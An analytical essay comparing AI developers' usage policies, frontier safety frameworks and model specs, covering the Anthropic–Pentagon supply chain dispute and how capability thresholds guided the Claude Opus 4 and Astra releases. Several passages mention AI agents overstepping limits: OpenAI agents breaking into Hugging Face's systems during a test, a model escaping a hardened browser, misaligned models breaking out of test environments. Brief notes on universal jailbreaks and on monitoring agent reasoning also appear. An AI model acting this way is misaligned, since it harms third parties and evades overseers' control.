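Until January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare" purposes. It then removed that phrase and allowed national security work consistent with its mission, such as discussions about cybersecurity tools to protect critical infrastructure. Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes* reports that OpenAI also dropped its ban on weapons development. That is doubtful, and in any case OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. The important change was that armed forces could become customers for work that did not involve weapons.

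OpenAI's policy dates from October 2025. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows only one later change, the removal of a list of interface languages from the header in June 2026. OpenAI's policy is shorter than Anthropic's policy of November 2026 and leaves more to human review.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans developing, procuring or using them | Bans designing, producing or testing them, and software for targeting, fire control or arming drones |
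| Surveillance | Bans social scoring and predicting crime solely from personal traits | Bans tracking people without their consent, and building or improving tools for it |
| Police and criminal justice decisions | Bans automating high-stakes decisions without human review | Bans making or even suggesting them |
| National security customers | Need OpenAI's prior approval | May negotiate tailored restrictions |

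The difference is clearest in police work. OpenAI prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including law enforcement, migration and national security. A detective could satisfy that rule by checking the model's suggestion before opening an investigation, but the suggestion itself violates Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also specifically prohibits facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management, though it permits aggregated analysis, legal research by police and courts, and tracking people who have agreed to it.

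Detailed rules can still be confusing. In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote its section on law enforcement because the exceptions for back-office and analytical tools had made it hard to tell what was allowed. The company said the permitted uses had not changed.

OpenAI has since written principles for its work with governments that look more like Google's old list. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced them in July. In the principles, OpenAI lists uses that it "will not support": mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions and uses of force without appropriate human judgment and accountability, and the evasion of legal obligations or oversight. The list restrains OpenAI as well as its customers, because it describes what work the company will take on.

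The qualifiers have also returned. OpenAI opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, which does not rule out monitoring that a legislature has authorised and constrained. "Appropriate" human judgment means that people must make informed decisions about the conditions in which a weapon operates, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but need not approve its every action. OpenAI scrutinises targeting more closely but does not ban it categorically, and it may also accept offensive military operations. This is hard to reconcile with the flat prohibition on weapons use in OpenAI's general policy, so a government customer must check its own contract to see which rules apply.

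OpenAI intends to clarify its principles through precedents, much as courts develop case law. This could eventually make words like "appropriate" more definite. OpenAI promises to share the precedents with its own staff, subject to legal and security obligations, and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles. People outside the company would therefore see the amended principles but not necessarily the cases behind them.

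### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Ordinary customers who dislike a usage policy can negotiate or go elsewhere. In 2026 the US government could also punish the supplier.

Anthropic says that in June 2024 it became the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified US networks, and in July 2025 it was one of four companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude. Anthropic's surveillance rules had already caused friction with federal law enforcement agencies, according to a Semafor report summarised in KnowTechie's *Anthropic says no to AI surveillance in Trump's America*.

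MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. It did not think current frontier models were reliable enough for such weapons, and it argued that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It considered the surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. These exceptions were much narrower than the weapons and surveillance bans in Anthropic's public policy, which suggests that the company was willing to compromise on some other parts of those bans.

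The main disagreement was over who should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. Its position is also supported by the democratic argument in OpenAI's July principles that accountable institutions, rather than a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. But a supplier may know better than its customer how often a model fails, and requiring uses to be lawful offers little protection where the law does not yet cover what AI can do.

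On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, announced that he would have the company designated a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. The designation let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Hegseth relied on two statutes, a military procurement provision known as section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and this led to two separate court cases.

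OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It announced three red lines: its technology would not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons systems or make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified deployments, including Anthropic's, and criticised laboratories that relied primarily on usage policies. OpenAI would keep control of its classifiers and monitoring, and engineers with security clearances would support the deployment.

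The contract is less absolute than the red lines. According to AI Spectrum India, it allows OpenAI's systems to be used for lawful purposes but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "where human control is required". This restriction may not apply to a weapon if neither the law nor Pentagon policy requires human control of it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains a clearer restriction, added on 2 March, that rules out domestic surveillance of US persons, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon accepted this limit from OpenAI one day before it formally designated Anthropic. The government therefore probably did not object to every limit on surveillance, but it may have objected to Anthropic's wording, to its public criticism or to the prospect of Anthropic interpreting the terms.

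In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the section 3252 designation. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling rested on both the statute and Anthropic's constitutional right to speak publicly about AI policy.

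Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the two rulings are compatible. The appeals court did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none, but it held that FASCSA requires only a reasonable finding of risk. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA required malicious intent as well.

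The majority's evidence is a particular problem for usage policies. The court accepted, as support for the finding of risk, that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

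Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties asked the court to reconsider. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before completing the required review, and that no company could keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation. The second argument is slightly overstated, since OpenAI obtained some safeguards. But the ruling gives a supplier good reason to keep quiet when it believes a military customer is about to break its terms.

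Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the section 3252 designation is blocked and the FASCSA designation stands.

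Mittelstadt had complained that developers give up nothing by signing up to a code. Keeping one had serious consequences for Anthropic, which claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays this figure from other outlets, but it is the company's own estimate and no court has assessed it. Harris and Cho also describe a surge in public use of Claude after the government acted, so standing firm may have brought some commercial benefit. The dispute shows that a usage restriction can be a serious commitment, but also that it is hard for a supplier to enforce against a government that controls access to a large market.

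### Where usage policies meet the frameworks

Usage policies and frontier safety frameworks overlap on the most severe forms of misuse. Anthropic forbids customers to design biological weapons, and its Responsible Scaling Policy is supposed to determine how strong the safeguards against such misuse must be. One of those safeguards is detecting Usage Policy violations, so the framework depends partly on the usage policy working. A classifier that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens helps implement both.

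Anthropic's framework leaves most other harms to the usage policy. Fraud, harassment, conventional weapons and surveillance have no capability threshold, so no test result obliges Anthropic to strengthen its protection against them before a release. OpenAI made a similar division when it moved persuasion, one of the four categories in its first framework, to its terms of service. This is a reasonable way to keep a framework focused on catastrophes, but it means that the uses most prominent in Google's 2018 list now fall under rules that a company can waive for a customer by contract.

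Detection is also likely to be weakest where some of those customers work. A developer can review millions of ordinary conversations but may have little access to a classified network. OpenAI accepts in its July principles that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive environments. It suggests giving government overseers access, supported by audit logs or misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. These measures would help only if the overseers were willing to act on what they found.

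### One surveillance contract under three kinds of document

Suppose the interior ministry of a democratic country wants to combine phone-location records, camera footage and social media posts to identify residents whom the police should investigate. The ministry has legal authority for the programme, and an officer will review each name before anyone opens a case.

Under its 2018 list, Google would have asked whether the system violated internationally accepted norms on surveillance. Staff who opposed the contract could have pointed to the scale of the monitoring and the residents' right to privacy, while those in favour could have cited the legal authority, the reviewing officer and similar programmes elsewhere. Google's role would also have mattered, since a custom system would be harder to defend than a general-purpose cloud service. Google could have reached either answer. Under its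 principles since 2025, Google would ask whether it had exercised appropriate oversight and due diligence, and would be less likely to refuse the contract.

Anthropic's Usage Policy is much clearer. It prohibits tracking people without their consent and using Claude to suggest whom to investigate. The ministry would be doing both, and having an officer review the results would not exempt it. If the ministry bought access through a cloud provider and concealed its purpose, Anthropic would have to detect the pattern before it could close the account. If the ministry openly asked for an exemption, Anthropic could grant it only by departing from its published position that the ban on domestic surveillance also applies to governments. OpenAI might approve the same request, but it would have to review the programme in advance and would probably want evidence that the legal constraints were real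 and that the officer did more than approve whatever the model produced.

A frontier safety framework would hardly affect OpenAI's decision about the contract. OpenAI would have tested the model for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If the model had crossed the High threshold for biology, OpenAI would need adequate safeguards against biological misuse before deploying it to anyone, including the ministry. Once those were in place, the framework would give OpenAI no reason to refuse the contract. If the ministry also wanted help breaking into residents' phones, the cybersecurity safeguards might apply to that hacking, but the location tracking could go ahead without it.

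## What happened to fairness, privacy and human rights

The frontier safety frameworks leave out other subjects of the 2018 principles besides surveillance. Fairness and privacy were among the five most common principles in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, but neither is a risk category in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

| Document | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Most common principles in 84 documents, 2019 | Transparency, justice or fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, privacy |
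| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that escape human control |
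| Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |

The frameworks' risk categories all fall under one of the five principles, avoiding harm, and cover only the most extreme harms. The frameworks address transparency and responsibility, which concern a company's own conduct, in their provisions on reporting and oversight, but they contain no counterpart to fairness or privacy.

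### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to decide which risks to include. If the risk a capability creates meets them, the capability becomes a "Tracked Category", and OpenAI tests for it before each major release and prepares safeguards. A footnote credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the criteria.

The criteria depend on a definition of severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The table compares two hypothetical cases. In one, thousands of employers use the same model to shortlist job applicants, and it ranks women slightly below equally qualified men. In the other, a model helps somebody make a biological weapon.

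| Criterion | Biological weapon | Biased hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path leads to severe harm | Yes, a novice could get expert help with laboratory work | The path to unfair rejections is clear, the path to severe harm is not |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Partly, through tests of knowledge and planning | Yes for the bias itself, by comparing matched applications |
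| Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's definition | Yes, an epidemic could kill millions | Only if many small losses count together |
| Net new: nobody could cause it in this way with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if novices could not do it before | No, except perhaps in scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel it at once or cannot repair it | Yes, nobody can recall a pathogen | Mostly no, since employers can correct decisions and pay compensation |

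Measurability is the criterion that biased hiring meets most clearly. An auditor can submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. The biological tests are less direct, because OpenAI cannot let a novice build a weapon. It instead tests whether a model can help at five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the biological agent, and treats the results as proxies for whether a novice could succeed with the model's help.

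Lost wages could add up to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. If 20 million job applicants each lost $10,000, the total would be $200 billion. But OpenAI would need a credible account of how one model caused losses on that scale, and lawyers would probably dispute every step of it.

The "net new" criterion is a bigger obstacle. Employers discriminated long before 2021, with and without software. OpenAI also counts harm as new if its scale, its cost or the people able to cause it are new, so one could argue that a single model rejecting the same people at thousands of firms qualifies. Even then, biased hiring would probably fail the last criterion because victims can sue and developers can retrain the model, although many applicants never learn why an employer rejected them.

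OpenAI does not track a risk just because it is severe. In 2025 it stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks and made them a "Research Category", partly because nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI promises further work on these risks but sets no capability thresholds for them. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear and radiological weapons.

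OpenAI kept AI self-improvement in its framework, even though it harms nobody directly. The company worries that AI research could accelerate until people can no longer oversee it, with consequences it calls hard to predict. That is a serious concern, but how it would lead to thousands of deaths is arguably less clear than how a biased model would lead to lost wages. The framework's criteria leave OpenAI considerable room for judgement.

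### Company standards for fairness and privacy

The subjects missing from the frameworks are mostly in other documents. OpenAI did not intend its framework to cover every harm, and the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* mentions bias mitigation as part of the company's wider approach to safety.

Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook, in 2022. The Standard turns the company's six principles into goals for product teams. A team whose system affects access to jobs, housing or credit has to compare outcomes for different demographic groups and minimise the disparities. This covers a biased hiring tool much more directly than anything in Microsoft's frontier framework. But the Standard sets no common limit on the remaining disparity, so how much is acceptable is largely up to the team and its reviewers.

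The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes fairness and privacy among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 for regulators, cites the NIST document as an influence but has no risk category for either. It discusses privacy mainly as information security, describing how OpenAI protects customer data from unauthorised access. Those protections would not stop a customer from using a model to compile a dossier on somebody else.

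Usage policies deal with some of these cases. Anthropic, for instance, requires a qualified person to review Claude's recommendations about employment. A reviewer can catch an absurd rejection but is unlikely to spot a small bias that shows up only across thousands of applicants.

### Values addressed to the model

Developers have also begun to write down how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it in training. Some principles in the 2023 version came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under the longer version of January 2026, Claude should weigh many values when deciding whether to help, including individual privacy, freedom from undue surveillance, and equal and fair treatment. Anthropic therefore addresses human rights in its constitution, though not in its safety framework.

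OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. The edition of 27 October 2025 calls human rights "paramount" to OpenAI's mission and lists red lines for all deployments (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and the company will not allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or manipulation. It also commits to protecting people's privacy when they interact with AI. The ban on mass surveillance has fewer qualifications than the one in OpenAI's principles for government work.

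Most of the Model Spec consists of instructions with different levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. System rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. The strength of a fairness rule therefore depends on its level. If an employer told the model to prefer younger applicants, a root rule against discrimination would require it to refuse, but the employer's instruction would override a guideline.

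*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists a rule headed "Uphold fairness" alongside others on privacy and political manipulation. Such a rule should work fairly well against an open instruction to discriminate. It is less useful against a hiring model that ranks women slightly lower, because each answer may look fair on its own.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's values in situations their instructions do not address. The five values it chose are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The list looks rather like a 2018 statement of principles, but it does not include fairness or privacy.

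Privacy nevertheless received more emphasis in the details. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a new section instructs the model to use context and memory proportionately and with respect for privacy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged but noticed that OpenAI's description of the root rules now puts more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking the law, and less on physical harm, which he considers a bad change. He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution.

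These documents answer part of the complaint about vagueness. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people could not debate which requests a model should refuse. The company adds examples of good and bad answers, and has released a set of test scenarios for comparing its models' behavior with the text. A reader can judge whether an answer breaks a rule, which was hardly possible with a one-word principle.

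The Model Spec is a target for how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully match the October text. OpenAI treats a mismatch that it has trained into a model as a serious bug. It has promised to hold back a release if a model reaches the High threshold for biology without adequate safeguards, but it has made no such promise for a model that scores badly on fairness.

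### The removal and return of persuasion

Persuasion, unlike fairness, was once covered by a frontier safety framework. OpenAI tracked it as a risk from 2023, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium", the highest risk rating at which the company could then deploy a model.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. It did not say which criteria they failed. Measurability does not easily explain the removal, because OpenAI had already been rating these risks, though ratings can be unreliable. The risks more likely failed on severity and novelty, since propaganda is old and it would be hard to show that a chatbot's arguments caused thousands of deaths.

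OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec prohibits manipulating people's political views, and its terms prohibit using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. The company said it would also investigate influence operations and support laws and technical standards on the origin of AI-generated content, because it believed many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Most of these measures take effect after a model is released, whereas the old persuasion category could have stopped a release.

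A year later, persuasion returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The category includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. The framework's other three risks are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assess the same four risks, which is probably why OpenAI included manipulation.

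Manipulation's return is much weaker than the list suggests. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks, though it calls most of those for loss of control exploratory, but it describes none for manipulation. It says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk and thinks that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) stressed that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that framework still leaves persuasion out. That could change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework.

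### The dispute over narrowing

OpenAI defends the narrow scope by saying it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 revision as a "sharper focus" combined with stronger requirements for safeguards. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI made a practical argument in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He thought persuasion was difficult to evaluate before deployment and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack, so it was reasonable to cover it in the terms of service.

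Persuasive ability has benign uses, whereas the ability to help make a pathogen into a weapon has few. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A model that does this and one that spreads the theories would get the same high score on a test that measures only persuasive ability.

Critics replied that OpenAI was neglecting people whom persuasion could already harm. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people with little understanding of AI and those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework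 2.0*, Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas.

Neither Radsch nor Etzioni offered measurements in these comments. OpenAI's own reports on influence operations do show that people misuse its models in this way, but how many people those operations persuade is a separate question.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, was more concerned about timing. She found it troubling that companies might lower a risk's priority just as their systems seemed to be "inching up" on it. The medium rating fits her description, but it does not show that OpenAI removed the category to avoid a high rating, and nobody has published evidence that a high rating was close.

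The case for narrowing is strongest for biological weapons. OpenAI can describe the capability it fears, test for it and state what must happen before release, steps that Hagendorff and Mittelstadt found missing from the principles. But testability does not explain all the exclusions. Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. This shows that a developer can commit to such a threshold, though it does not prove that the tests behind it are good.

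Fairness is even easier to test in some settings, and OpenAI's framework links to the company's study of fairness in chatbots. The developer of the hiring model could promise not to sell it until the average gap in scores between matched applications from men and women fell below a published figure. The "net new" criterion would still exclude that promise from the Preparedness Framework, but a company could make it in another document.

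## Capability thresholds and if-then conditions

A promise not to sell a hiring model until its bias fell below a published figure would be an if-then commitment. Frontier safety frameworks use the same form for much more severe risks. Holden Karnofsky's essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), sets out this form. Under the commitments it describes, a developer delays deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare its safeguards. In one example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure consumers cannot easily get this help from it.

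A company that makes a conditional promise can commit to expensive safeguards before it knows when a dangerous capability will appear. It can also release models without those safeguards if the models lack the capability.

### From a threat to a decision

To set its rules on cyberattacks in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI starts with a threat, such as attackers using a model to do work that currently limits how many targets they can hit. It then defines two capability thresholds and attaches safeguards to each.

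| Step | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers automate existing kinds of attack and carry out many more of them | A single attacker hacks military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself |
| Capability threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a general goal |
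| Required safeguards | Security controls during development, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards throughout development, to a standard OpenAI had not yet written |
| If they are missing | OpenAI does not deploy the model | OpenAI halts further development |

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment.

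OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers before deploying it. It sets a score for each test in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The tests are meant to show the most a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and gives it the best available tools. If the results are unclear, staff can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

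An internal advisory group weighs the scores with the other evidence and recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed. According to OpenAI, the group found that o3 and o4-mini, the first models launched under this version of the framework, did not reach High in any category. The framework therefore required no special safeguards for their release.

If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each and decide how well those safeguards must perform. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

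### What would count as a breach

Google promised in 2018 that its AI systems would "be built and tested for safety". It committed to testing them in constrained environments "in appropriate cases" and monitoring them after deployment.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July sets a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, which block dangerous questions and answers about such weapons.

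Suppose each company released a model with expert knowledge of biology and no such filter. Google could point to whatever tests it had run, or argue that no more were needed. It would clearly have broken its promise only if it had done almost nothing. Anthropic would have broken its promise if the model was over the threshold, however many tests it had run. Its only defence would be that the model was below the threshold, which outside experts could test by trying to get dangerous help from it.

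The threshold is still open to interpretation because Anthropic does not define how much more often a novice has to succeed before the help counts as significant. A model that saved a chemistry graduate two weeks of reading would probably fall below the threshold, and one that corrected every failed experiment would probably exceed it, but many models will fall between these two cases.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

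On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, the first model to receive them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but said that, unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

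This followed the policy then in force. Under the policy's first version, Anthropic relied on tests it had specified in advance. Its record of changes shows that since October 2024 it had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had no such case for Opus 4, so it had to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. The rule about missing safeguards did not apply, because Anthropic had prepared the protections before the launch.

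However, on 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state.

Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using the model without its filters, and that they were more likely to do this through a universal jailbreak, a way around the restrictions on many different questions, than by stealing the model. The argument is plausible, since a thief needs a lot of computing power to run a frontier model, while someone using a jailbreak needs only an account. But the timing makes it unclear whether Anthropic changed the standard on its merits or because it could not meet the old one in time. Its March 2025 text had also dropped the requirement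 to define evaluations for the next safety level before developing a model like Opus 4.

### OpenAI's Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI used almost the same words on 7 August 2026 about Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stresses that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

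The framework supported acting at this stage. It requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards before making a formal finding if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and to add safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI may have acted a little earlier than the framework required, because "cannot rule out" is a lower bar than "likely".

It is harder to say whether OpenAI paused enough. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The framework's text is stricter, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

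On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned training run remained on hold, and many tasks involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

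OpenAI also had another reason to pause. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. The 18 August post gives both this incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause only to the incident. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the threshold alone would have stopped the training.

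In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, so the public learned only after the main halt was over that the model had crossed the highest threshold.

OpenAI can argue that it kept to the text. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and by the end of August it had stricter rules for isolating models, restricting their network access and monitoring them. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A complete halt would also have interfered with the training and testing that OpenAI used to check whether its safeguards worked.

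But *Path to Astra* describes only in general terms what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve. It does not identify a finished Critical standard or the date OpenAI adopted one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company resumed the large run because it had met the condition in its framework or because it was satisfied with the progress so far.

OpenAI also seems to have missed its own target. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, and the designation two weeks later mentions no new version. Which text was in force is somewhat unclear, because SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) describes a 29-page framework and the April 2025 version has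 21 pages. But the Critical threshold OpenAI quoted in August matches the 2025 wording almost exactly.

Fortune (2026) notes that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at the Critical level. OpenAI released it in September with restrictions. A small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Ordinary users got a more cautious model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action before continuing, while for developers using OpenAI's API the task would stop.

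These restrictions burdened OpenAI and its customers, and a promise only to test for safety would not have required them. The threshold influenced OpenAI's decisions, though whether the company complied with the halt is open to dispute.

### Ambiguous thresholds

Astra's designation depended on considerable interpretation. To meet the first of two alternative conditions, a model must exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". In one of the two main expert assessments OpenAI described, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In the other, it combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

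It is unclear whether two systems count as "many". OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have relied on the alternative condition, which requires novel attacks on well-defended targets but does not specify how many. Despite the doubt, OpenAI chose the stricter classification. A company under more commercial pressure could interpret the same wording differently and classify the model as High.

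Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress became twice as fast, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

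Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 9 (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow in a year by a factor of 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision covers the case where a company's AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose effective computing power would grow only threefold in a year without the tools, but the tools keep growth at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases, yet Anthropic would not count the second condition as met because progress had not accelerated. This fits its aim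 of detecting runaway improvement, and it also means that models could be responsible for half of all progress without meeting that condition.

### Tests that saturate and tests of the wrong thing

A precise threshold is of little use if tests cannot measure how close a model is to it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. A perfect score does not show how much more the model can do. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, the possibility that the model's training data might have included material from the test.

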